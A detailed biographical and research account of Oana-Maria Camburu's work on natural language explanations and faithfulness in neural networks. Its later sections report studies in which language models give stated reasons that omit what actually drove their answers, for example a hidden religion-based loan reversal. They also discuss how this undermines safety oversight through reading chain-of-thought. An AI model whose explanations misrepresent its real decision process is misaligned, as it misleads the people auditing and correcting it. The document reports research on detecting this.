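# Oana-Maria Camburu: career and research on explaining neural networks

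## Education, posts, funding and collaborators

Oana-Maria Camburu is a computer scientist who studies whether AI systems can explain their decisions in ordinary language, and whether the reasons they give are the real ones. She is an Assistant Professor in Machine Learning in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. Her staff page lists her research interests as natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), visual-textual applications, explainability (making AI systems' decisions understandable to people), chain-of-thought, medical applications, safe AI and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Most of her publications concern explainability. She also belongs to the college's Centre for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence, according to the centre's *People* page.

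### The problem and its terms

A neural network learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A deep network passes its input through many non-linear functions in sequence. This depth is much of the reason such networks perform so well, but it also means nobody can see why a network made a decision just by inspecting the finished system.

Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), uses hospital records of pneumonia patients to illustrate the danger of trusting a neural network for its accuracy alone. Neural networks were much better than traditional methods at predicting which patients would do badly. But in the records, patients with a history of asthma died less often, even though asthma raises the risk, because they got quicker and closer attention. A network that relied on this misleading pattern would be dangerous to use on a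 ward, despite looking accurate on the records. Camburu wrote in the slides for a later talk, *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations* (2022), "We cannot trust black-box models just because they have high test accuracies."

A feature-based explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered to a model's answer, such as words in a text or regions of an image. It often comes from a post-hoc method, which explains an already trained model without changing it. A natural language explanation gives the reason for an answer in ordinary sentences, written by a person or a model. When a model explains its own answer this way, the explanation is called a self-explanation.

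In the 2022 talk, Camburu gave the example of a self-driving car that stops and, when the passenger asks why, replies that a person is crossing. She argued for explanations in sentences partly by citing a 2020 study of 197 data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, in which few participants could accurately describe the visualisations from feature-importance tools. She also argued that a sentence can supply background knowledge missing from the input and that it suits a dialogue between user and machine. A model may also learn more from training examples with human-written explanations than from examples with only labels.

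A particular problem with explanations written as sentences is that they can sound plausible but omit a deciding factor. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns £2,400 a month and pays £900 of it towards existing debts. It gives the explanation "The applicant's debts are too high for her income", which a loan officer would find reasonable. Then someone changes only the postcode on the form and runs the model again, and it approves the loan. The postcode changed the decision, but the explanation didn't mention it.

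That explanation has plausibility (how convincing it is to a person) but lacks faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer). The debts may also have counted, so the sentence about them may be true, but it leaves out something important. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The loan officer would think "Refused because of the applicant's postcode" a terrible reason, even though it is the one the officer most needs to hear.

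Only the second run of the model exposed the first explanation, and careful reading would not have done so. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which Camburu co-wrote, reports a real case of this kind. Adding one sentence about an applicant's religion reversed a language model's loan decision, but religion never appeared as a factor in the model's stated reasoning.

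A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and some safety researchers hope to supervise models by reading it. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), Camburu and her co-authors point out that this strategy depends on the written reasons being the true ones. They also distinguish whether the answer depends on the written reasoning from whether the explanation reflects how the model decided. An answer can't depend on an explanation written after it, but that explanation can still reflect how the model decided, which is the question the paper examines.

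In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, another paper from the same group, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) warn that a more capable model's reasoning may be more plausible without being more faithful. Anyone auditing such a model for safety would then be checking reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answers.

### Degrees and posts

Camburu holds an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique, near Paris, and an MSc in machine learning. The biography in WING-NUS's notice of *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, a talk she gave to a research group at the National University of Singapore, lists both degrees in a single phrase that ends with the École Polytechnique, so it is unclear whether the school also awarded the MSc.

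The French degree system doesn't make clear whether Camburu's master's was part of her engineering diploma or a separate degree. Ana-Maria Cretu, who holds the same diploma and later worked with Camburu at Oxford, describes it as equivalent to a bachelor's and a master's together. But Cretu also has a separate MSc from EPFL in Switzerland, so a second master's from elsewhere would not be unusual. Camburu's biography gives no year for either degree.

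She then took a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) at Linacre College. Her starting date is not on record, but she had begun by 2016, because her thesis lists a conference paper from that year among the work she co-authored during the DPhil. That paper was about producing descriptions that pick out one object in an image. Nando de Freitas guided her at the beginning, and her supervisors were Phil Blunsom and Thomas Lukasiewicz, both of Oxford's computer science department. In 2018 she published e-SNLI with her two supervisors and Tim Rocktäschel. This dataset adds human-written explanations to a standard collection of examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither.

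Her doctoral work outside explanation included three papers, published in 2019 and 2020 with Vid Kocijan, Cretu and others, on working out which noun a pronoun refers to. She left these out of her thesis. She also co-supervised three master's theses. Cretu wrote one on representing sentences, for EPFL in 2018. Vlad Barvinko and Virginie Do wrote the other two at Oxford in 2019, both on natural language explanations or a closely related topic, and Do published with Camburu in 2020.

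The title page of Camburu's thesis, *Explaining deep neural networks*, is dated Hilary 2020, the Oxford term that runs from January to March. Shimon Whiteson and Kyunghyun Cho examined the thesis. Oxford's online record lists its deposit date as 13 October 2020.

Camburu stayed in the same department as a postdoctoral researcher and still held that post in July 2021, when she gave a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The tutorial slides include two minimum conditions for a useful explanation. It should suit its audience, meaning people can understand it and find it satisfactory, and it should align with the model's actual decision-making. These conditions are close to plausibility and faithfulness.

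She next worked at University College London (UCL). The slides for her talk on 26 May 2022 list her as "Early Career Leverhulme Fellow at UCL", so she moved from Oxford at some point in the ten months after the tutorial. The talk was part of a seminar series at Imperial, in the department that later employed her. By 6 June 2023 she was a Senior Research Fellow at UCL, according to the biography in *Can AI Models Give Us Correct, Faithful, and Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2023), a University of Edinburgh seminar notice.

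By then she expected more of an explanation than she had in 2021. She thought it should be correct, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is of little use; faithful, because a model that misleads users about its reasons may distort their decisions; and consistent with the model's other explanations. She later became a Principal Research Fellow, though the date is not public.

The earliest dated evidence of Camburu at Imperial is her biography in King's College London NLP's *Thoughts You Can Trust?* (2025), the notice for a talk on 12 November 2025. The biography lists her as an Assistant Professor and describes her UCL post in the past tense. Neither the notice nor Imperial's staff page gives her start date at Imperial.

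Her publications do little to date her move to Imperial. Siegel and colleagues' paper first came out in March 2025 and now lists her at Imperial, but they revised it in July 2026, so it doesn't show that she had moved by March 2025. She has also kept a link with UCL and lists both institutions on her 2026 papers.

### Funding and honours

Camburu completed her doctorate with support from a scholarship from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and a J.P. Morgan PhD Fellowship. She received the fellowship for her work on explainability.

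The same line of work led to Camburu's role as a co-investigator, sharing responsibility with the project leader, on "Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations" at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. She also gave talks under that title. The biography published by WING-NUS, from her time as an Oxford postdoc, does not give the project's dates, the amount of funding or the names of other investigators.

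The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, paid for her fellowship at UCL. Its Early Career Fellowships are for researchers who have a publication record but have not yet held a permanent full-time academic post, according to the University of Manchester's *University secures eight Leverhulme early career fellowships* (2025). They provide three years of support, according to the University of Oxford's *Ten Leverhulme Early Career Fellowships awarded to Oxford social scientists* (2026). Camburu held hers by May 2022. If it ran for the usual three years, it ended by about May 2025, which would fit a move to Imperial that year. This end date is inferred from the scheme's rules, and fellowships can be extended or interrupted.

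The fellowship supported Camburu during work on *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study by Maxime Kayser, Bayar Menzat and colleagues of how explanations affect clinicians who read chest X-rays, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The paper also won her most prominent prize, an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the main conferences in the field. She lists the award under *Selected publications* on her website and shares it with nine co-authors. Kayser is listed first and Camburu last, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior researcher who directed the work.

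Camburu's most recent known grant is a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced these grants in December 2023 to pay outside researchers for work on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. Camburu and her co-authors acknowledge one in three papers, those by Siegel, Arcuschin and Cheah and their colleagues. All three are about whether someone overseeing a language model can trust the reasons it states. In her thesis, Camburu had argued for explanations mainly from the needs of patients, clients, doctors, judges and developers, so the grant coincides with a shift in what she wants explanations for. She now lists "Safe AI" and "Alignment" among her interests.

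### Collaborators

Lukasiewicz, who co-supervised Camburu's doctorate, has worked with her longer than anyone else on her publication list and was still a co-author on the clinical study in 2024. Blunsom, her other supervisor, published with her from 2018 to 2020, during her doctoral years. Pasquale Minervini joined them for a 2020 paper on models that contradict themselves, then wrote two more papers with Camburu, published in 2024 while she was at UCL. Zeynep Akata worked with her on explanations for images in 2020 and 2021, near the end of her time at Oxford. Kayser, who trained in health data science at Oxford, led papers with her in 2021 and 2022, and another in 2024 after she had left for UCL. Pepa Atanasova was first author of their 2023 paper on testing faithfulness, which also appears on the University of Oxford's *Oana-Maria Camburu* page although Camburu was at UCL by then. Noah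 Siegel, of Google DeepMind and UCL, and María Pérez-Ortiz, of UCL, first published with her in 2024 and have continued since her move to Imperial. Siegel and Camburu shared the advising equally on the 2026 paper by Cheah and colleagues. Iván Arcuschin, of Poseidon Research, and David Chanin, of UCL, worked with her after she moved to Imperial, as joint first authors of the 2026 study of biases that models leave unstated.

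## The Oxford doctorate, "Explaining Deep Neural Networks"

### How she came to the subject

The earliest paper that Camburu lists from her doctorate is about describing photographs. In *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) trained a system to describe one object in a picture so that a listener could pick it out. If several men in a photograph are wearing blue, for example, "the man who is touching his head" may identify one of them when "the man wearing blue" would not. They penalised the system for any description that would fit another object in the same picture. Camburu did most of her part as an intern at Google. The task is easier to score than ordinary captioning because a description is good if the listener finds the object, but there turned out to be no such convenient test for explanations.

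Camburu's papers on pronouns came out after e-SNLI, alongside her work on explanation. They dealt with sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of such sentences, which its designers intended to require common sense. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), by Kocijan, Cretu, Camburu and two colleagues, addressed the challenge itself. In *WikiCREM* (2019), Kocijan, Camburu and colleagues then made 2.4 million training examples by hiding repeated names in Wikipedia passages, which a language model had to identify. Their models matched or beat the previous best results on six of seven test sets. By 2019 several systems had passed 90% accuracy on the Winograd challenge,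 according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

In the introduction to her thesis, Camburu attributes her choice of topic to a growing demand for explanations that people can understand. The pneumonia records are her main example of why accuracy is not enough. She also cites doubts about the fairness of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and experiments in which imperceptible changes to an image changed a network's answer. Explanations might also help scientists, since a network may have found patterns in data that no person has noticed.

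The first two of the thesis's four contributions concern feature-based explanations, and the other two concern explanations in sentences.

### More than one correct explanation

Camburu shows that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation, although much of the research on feature-based explanations seemed to assume that each has only one, which a good method should find. Her example is an invented model that scores film reviews. The model gives 0.9 to any review containing "very good". Otherwise, it gives 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. So "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7.

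Shapley values are one way to explain that score. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. A word's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. If "nice" goes in before "good", it adds 0.7. If it goes in after "good", it raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, so it adds 0.1. Its value is the average of the two, 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it goes in first and nothing if it goes in second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to the model's score of 0.7.

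Another way is to look for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of words that produces the same prediction by itself and from which no word can be dropped. Here that subset contains only "nice".

Both explanations are right. The model used only "nice" to score this review, but if "nice" were removed, "good" would keep the score almost as high. Shapley values reflect the model's behaviour on altered versions of the review, while the minimal subset reflects only its behaviour on the review as written. The two methods can even rank words in a different order of importance. The model gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9 because of "very good", yet "nice" has a Shapley value of 0.367 and "very" only 0.116.

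Sometimes neither a minimal subset nor Shapley values are enough to explain a prediction. Camburu imagines a model that adds up the opinions in a review of a beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste. The smell and taste cancel out, so the minimal subset omits both, although the model used them. The Shapley values include both but make the taste look almost irrelevant.

These models are invented, so they prove that the two kinds of explanation can differ but don't show how often they do. Camburu noted that the two often coincide. But researchers had been comparing methods of the two kinds as if all the methods had the same purpose, and she argued that anyone proposing a method should state which kind of explanation it is meant to find.

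### Testing the methods that explain

It is hard to check an explanation of a neural network's decision because nobody knows how the network really made it. Researchers often assumed that an accurate model must be using sensible words, and marked an explanation as correct if it pointed to those words. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) wanted a test that did not rely on this assumption.

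They used an existing kind of network with two parts. The first part selects some words from a beer review, and the second predicts a rating from those words alone. The words left out should therefore be irrelevant, which makes it possible to catch a post-hoc method's mistakes.

However, the two parts train together and may develop a private code, which the paper calls a handshake. Suppose the first part selects only "very" whenever the input contains "very good", and the second part has learned to give "very" a high score. Then "good" affected the rating even though the second part never received it. The idea drew on 2016 research into networks that learn to communicate. Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the test, did that research with Camburu's early mentor de Freitas, her later examiner Whiteson and another colleague.

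To remove such cases, the team fed the selected words back into the network as if they were a whole review, and kept the original review only if the network selected all the same words again. In the handshake example, "very" on its own would lead to a different selection, so the team would discard the review. This step removed 72% of the reviews for aroma, probably including many harmless ones.

The team then deleted each selected word in turn. If the rating moved by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they counted the word as clearly relevant. They discarded reviews with no such word, which left about 44,600 reviews across three aspects of beer. A method failed on a review if it ranked any unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

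They tested three popular methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values. L2X looks for a fixed number of words that carry the most information about the prediction. The table gives the percentage of reviews in which each method ranked an irrelevant word first.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
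| LIME | 4.24 | 14.79 | 2.92 |
| SHAP | 4.74 | 4.24 | 2.65 |
| L2X | 6.58 | 12.95 | 12.77 |

Smaller mistakes were more common. Depending on the aspect, SHAP ranked at least one irrelevant word too high in 9% to 17% of reviews, LIME in 14% to 32%, and L2X in 29% to 32%. In one palate review, the network had relied only on the word "gorgeous", but L2X's top five words left it out and included words such as "mouthfeel" and "lacing". Camburu writes in the thesis that such an explanation could make people trust the network less, even though it had used an informative word.

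LIME and SHAP each beat L2X on most of the measures, even though the test suits L2X's kind of explanation rather than theirs. One possible reason is that L2X requires the user to specify in advance how many words matter, which users rarely know. The team had to estimate the number from words that people had highlighted.

The 2019 paper offers guarantees about which words are irrelevant, but Camburu is more cautious in the thesis. Two unselected words might cancel each other out, as in the beer example. Or a review might contain two sets of words that would each justify the rating, and the network might select only one. In either case the test could penalise a method unfairly. Passing the test would not prove that a method is faithful, since it covers only the words whose role is known.

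### e-SNLI

To train a model to write explanations in sentences, Camburu first needed examples. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is a premise and a hypothesis, labelled as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. The team paid 6,325 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, to explain the labels, and collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair kept back for testing.

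In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Workers had to highlight the words they thought decided the label, then use at least half of them in the explanation. The web page blocked explanations that were very short, copied one of the sentences or used only highlighted words. For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because they tended to mix up the two sentences. The team also searched for explanations that followed an uninformative template, such as the whole premise followed by "implies" and the whole hypothesis, and replaced the 11% that matched.

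Camburu graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and still found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was about twice that for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the argument. Any model trained on e-SNLI therefore learns from some bad explanations, and any automatic comparison with the human explanations treats those bad ones as correct.

#### Hiding the premise

Other researchers had already found that a model given only the hypothesis could choose the right SNLI label 67% of the time, because some words appear mostly with one label. "Sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions. To test whether such shortcuts would also produce correct explanations, Camburu's team trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the same 100 test examples, the first got 66 labels right, while the second's explanations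 scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete arguments.

In the thesis, Camburu takes this as evidence that models giving correct explanations are more reliable than models giving only correct labels. The result does suggest that shortcuts that produce the correct label rarely produce a correct explanation. But part of the gap arises because a good explanation usually has to mention something in the premise, which the network could not see, and because writing a correct sentence is harder than choosing one of three labels. The test also used separate networks for the two tasks, so it cannot show that a model with a good explanation chose its label for the reason it gave.

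#### Explaining after the answer or before it

The team then built models that took both sentences as input. In the predict-then-explain design, the model predicted a label and then generated an explanation for it. In the explain-then-predict design, it generated the explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone. This works on e-SNLI because an explanation's wording usually indicates the label, and the second network reached 96.83% accuracy on human-written explanations. One version of this design used attention to draw on individual words in the two sentences as it generated the explanation.

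| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations when the label was right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label only | 84.01% | none written |
| Predict then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The label figures cover the whole test set, but the explanation figures come from the first 100 test examples, which the team graded by hand. Explaining after the answer barely lowered accuracy, though about two-thirds of the explanations were wrong. Explaining first lowered accuracy by over two percentage points and gave much better explanations. The order may not account for all of the improvement, because the team chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model for label accuracy and those of the other two for the quality of their text. These were small recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word,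 and their scores are now of historical interest.

The team graded explanations by hand because the automatic score, BLEU, was misleading. BLEU measures how much a text's wording overlaps with reference texts. Human explanations scored 22.51 on average when each was compared with two others for the same pair. The predict-then-explain model scored 22.40, although only about a third of its explanations were correct.

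Camburu also tested whether training on explanations improves a model's performance on other tasks and datasets. The predict-then-explain model's sentence representations did significantly better than the label-only model's on four of ten other language tasks and significantly worse on one. On two other inference datasets, the gain in label accuracy was less than 0.3 percentage points. The model's explanations transferred poorly, and on MultiNLI, which covers a wider range of writing and speech, only 1.92% of those accompanying a correct label were right.

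A correct explanation may not be faithful to how the model decided. In the thesis, Camburu defines a correct explanation as a sound argument for the right label, whatever happened inside the model. She tried to bring correctness and faithfulness closer together by having the model write its explanation before predicting the label, so that the label depended on the explanation. But the network that writes the explanation is also a black box. In 2018, the team wrote that explaining first gave more confidence that a correct label came from the right reasons. By 2020, Camburu was saying that more research was needed to know whether the explanations were reliable clues to how the model reached its predictions.

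### Models that contradict themselves

Checking whether a model's explanations agree with each other is one way to look for problems without seeing inside the model. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues did this in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), using the best explainer from e-SNLI, the explain-then-predict model with attention.

They took an explanation the model had given and wrote sentences that would contradict it, sometimes just by deleting "not". In other cases they replaced the stock phrasing for one label with that for another, so "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".

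They then looked for an input that would make the model give one of these contradictory explanations. They trained a second network to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis. They gave the original model this new hypothesis with the old premise, and checked whether its explanation exactly matched one of their contradictory sentences.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis that he was outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." Given the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

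Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Some of the new hypotheses were garbled, such as one about a kid "riding a helmet". Camburu checked 100 pairs and judged 82 of the hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine pairs, a success rate of about 4.51%. The search accepted only exact matches, so it probably missed contradictions that were worded differently.

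The rate comes from a deliberate search for contradictions, so it is weak evidence of how often a user would meet one. Camburu also searched by hand and found none in the first 50 test examples or in 20 sampled explanations that mentioned a woman. When she swapped "bird" and "swan" in a pair of sentences, the model correctly explained that a swan is a bird but not all birds are swans.

A contradiction between a model's explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in an explanation or in how the model made its decision. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog. Asked whether there is an animal in it, the model answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a Husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The model might have detected the dog but answered no for some other reason, which would make the second explanation unfaithful. Or it might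 really have failed to detect the dog when it processed the second question. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in how it made the decision. Camburu left telling these cases apart to future work, and researchers later used e-SNLI to test more direct checks of faithfulness.

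## Testing explanations at Oxford and UCL

By the end of her doctorate, Camburu could train a model to write explanations but could check them only indirectly. Over the next four years, she worked increasingly on how to check them. In July 2021 she set out the problems in a tutorial with Zeynep Akata, then a professor at the University of Tübingen.

In *Natural-XAI*, Camburu and Akata argued, much as Camburu did in the 2022 talk, that explanations in sentences may be easier to understand, teach models more than labels alone and let users question a system about its decisions.

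They also listed four challenges. A model might learn to write correct explanations that are unrelated to how it reaches its answers. Human-written explanations are expensive to collect, so models would have to learn from very few or none. Automatic scores could not reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones. In some tasks, such as scientific discovery, nobody may know the reasons behind the right answer, so it is unclear whether a model could learn to explain it.

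In the tutorial, Camburu and Akata also argued that when a model writes its own explanations, plausible ones can justifiably increase people's trust in it. They cited the e-SNLI experiment in which shortcuts often produced the right label but rarely a correct explanation. They also cited a study by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which AI predictions tended to improve people's decisions but adding feature-based explanations made no clear difference. They suggested repeating that study with explanations written in sentences. Camburu later helped run a study of that kind with doctors, and its results gave reasons to doubt the argument about trust.

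In a talk at the University of Edinburgh in June 2023, Camburu said explanations should be correct, faithful and consistent. She wanted consistency because a model whose explanations seem to contradict each other is unlikely to be trustworthy. Her doctoral work had tested consistency by searching for contradictions. Her next studies dealt with correctness, mostly for images, and then with faithfulness.

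### Photographs and chest X-rays

In *e-ViL* (2021), Kayser, Camburu and colleagues designed a standard way for people to score explanations of answers about images, and used it to compare four models on three datasets. If asked why a girl in a photograph seems happy, one person might mention her broad smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both explanations could be correct, but they share few words, so a score based on matching words would give one a low score when compared with the other.

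They built one of the datasets from e-SNLI by replacing each premise with the photograph it originally described. This made some labels wrong, because a photograph shows more than its caption. The caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are in a church, but the photograph may show an outdoor wedding. The team checked a sample and found that 38.6% of the "neutral" labels were wrong. They had workers relabel the neutral test examples and used software to filter the training examples, but they estimated that 24% to 30% of the neutral training labels were still wrong. The finished dataset has over 430,000 examples.

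To score an explanation, a rater first answered the question about the image, and the team discarded the rating if the answer was wrong. The rater then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" scored 1, "weak yes" two-thirds, "weak no" one-third and "no" zero, and the team averaged the scores of three raters. Each rater also scored a human-written explanation for the same image without knowing which was which.

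The best model averaged 68.5 out of 100 across the three datasets, and the human-written explanations averaged 79.3. The team then compared ten automatic scores with the human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best automatic score had a correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. On a dataset of film stills that required more background knowledge, the best correlation was 0.138. The raters judged plausibility, and the team left faithfulness to future work.

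Collecting explanations is harder in medicine because the writers have to be experts. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) instead used explanations that radiologists had already written. Camburu did most of her part of the work while still at Oxford. The team searched 227,827 radiology reports for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", which often link a diagnosis to its evidence. They used software to identify the medical findings in each sentence, and worked out with a radiologist which findings could count as evidence for which diagnoses. For instance, consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) is evidence for pneumonia.

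This produced 38,003 explanations, and a team member judged 92 of a sample of 100 correct. A clinician then rated explanations for 50 scans from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The best of three models averaged 2.90, close to the radiologists' 3.20. But the radiologists' score was low partly because the clinician sometimes disagreed with them, and partly because some of their explanations referred to earlier scans that the clinician couldn't see.

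*WeNLEX* (2026) describes the dataset, MIMIC-NLE, as still the only known one of its kind. It also reports that the dataset is heavily unbalanced, with about 77% of the explanations citing lung opacity, a general term for a pale area on the scan. A model trained on MIMIC-NLE learns how radiologists justify a diagnosis, which may not be how the model reached its own.

### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

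To test faithfulness directly, researchers need to know at least one thing that affected a model's answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues learned this by changing the input themselves.

They took an example that the model had already answered and inserted a word or short phrase. If the answer changed, the insertion had made a difference, so they counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it mentioned none of the inserted words. In one example, the premise described a man in a black suit and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral. When the team changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became contradiction, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

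To find insertions, the team trained a second model, the editor, to suggest words that would change the answer, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Both the editor and the models under test were versions of T5-base, a fairly small language model from Google. The tests used e-SNLI and two datasets about common sense. In CoS-E, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in ComVE, it picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

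The table combines both kinds of insertion and gives the range across four ways of setting up the model.

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer and went unmentioned | Share of changed answers where this happened |
|---|---:|---:|
| e-SNLI | 31–37% | 49–58% |
| CoS-E | 49–59% | 82–88% |
| ComVE | 43–52% | 74–84% |

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary explanation is unfaithful, because the team tried many insertions on each example, and trying more would probably have raised the figures. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that mentioned that part could then be partly faithful. The team assumed such cases were rare but did not test this.

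Their second test gave the model only the reasons stated in its explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the answer, the model should have given the same answer again. One e-SNLI model answered neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The team turned this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat." The model now answered entailment, which contradicted its explanation.

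For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. A model had correctly picked "Monkeys have long necks" over "Giraffes have long necks" as the sentence that defied common sense, and explained that monkeys have short necks. But when "Monkeys have short necks" replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked it as the one that defied common sense.

Between 23% and 40% of ComVE explanations failed this test. Only 8% to 10% of e-SNLI explanations failed, but the team could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs. Among those they could rebuild, the failure rate was about 17% to 24%. They couldn't rebuild CoS-E inputs because that dataset's explanations don't follow regular patterns.

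The results are also relevant to Camburu's earlier hope that explaining first would make explanations more trustworthy. In one setup, one model wrote the explanation, and a separate model received it and then chose the answer. This setup left slightly more insertions unmentioned on e-SNLI and ComVE, and clearly more on CoS-E, than a single model trained to do both. On the rebuilding test, it did worse than the single model on e-SNLI but much better on ComVE. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking among the four setups.

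### Measuring shifts in probability

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), which Camburu co-wrote, pointed out two flaws in the insertion test. A model could pass every time by copying its whole input into the explanation, since the copy would always include the inserted word. The test also counts a word as important only if it changes the model's top answer, so a word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

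Their alternative measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities. They add up the absolute changes in the probability of every possible answer and halve the total. For example, when asked whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny, a model assigned 75.0% to neutral, 23.6% to contradiction and 0.1% to entailment. When the team described the horses as "joyous", neutral fell to 4.9%, contradiction rose to 94.4% and entailment stayed the same. These changes of 70.1 and 70.8 percentage points give a shift of about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

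They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score near 1 means explanations mention the words that mattered and leave out those that didn't, while a score of 0 means whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to how much it mattered.

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and someone tries two insertions. "Old" moves the probability of yes from 49% to 51%, a shift of 0.02 that changes the answer. "Broken" moves it from 1% to 49%, a shift of 0.48 that leaves the answer at no. The two measures then give opposite verdicts:

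| Inserted words that the explanations mention | Insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Only "broken" | Fails, because "old" changed the answer | 1 |
| Only "old" | Passes | −1 |
| Both, by copying the input | Passes | None, as mentions never vary |

A real test needs far more than two insertions. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and used a language model to filter out the insertions that made the least sense. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. ECQA is a set of common-sense questions with longer human explanations than CoS-E. These are the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), when it gave its explanation after its answer.

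| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions left unmentioned | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the old measure and worst on the new one. Its explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. The e-SNLI score of 0.411 is better but still modest.

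The largest model had the highest correlation on e-SNLI and ComVE. The team followed up on this pattern in 2025 with many more models. Explaining first again gave mixed results, with lower correlations on e-SNLI and higher ones on ComVE at all three sizes.

The new measure still checks only whether a word is present, so an explanation that used the word in a nonsensical argument would pass and one that used a synonym would fail. The models also wrote their explanations after seeing 20 human-written examples, so a low score may partly reflect the style of those examples.

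### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs before and after a change, without examining how it works inside. A model might use one process to answer and a different one to explain, and its answer and explanation might still agree.

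They also ran eight tests, including both tests by Atanasova and colleagues, on 11 models. The results varied widely between tests. For one Llama 2 model, the share of explanations that passed on 100 e-SNLI examples ranged from 1% to 65%. Some of this variation is unsurprising, because some tests examined explanations written after the answer and others examined reasoning written before it. Still, a single pass rate is weak evidence of a model's faithfulness in general.

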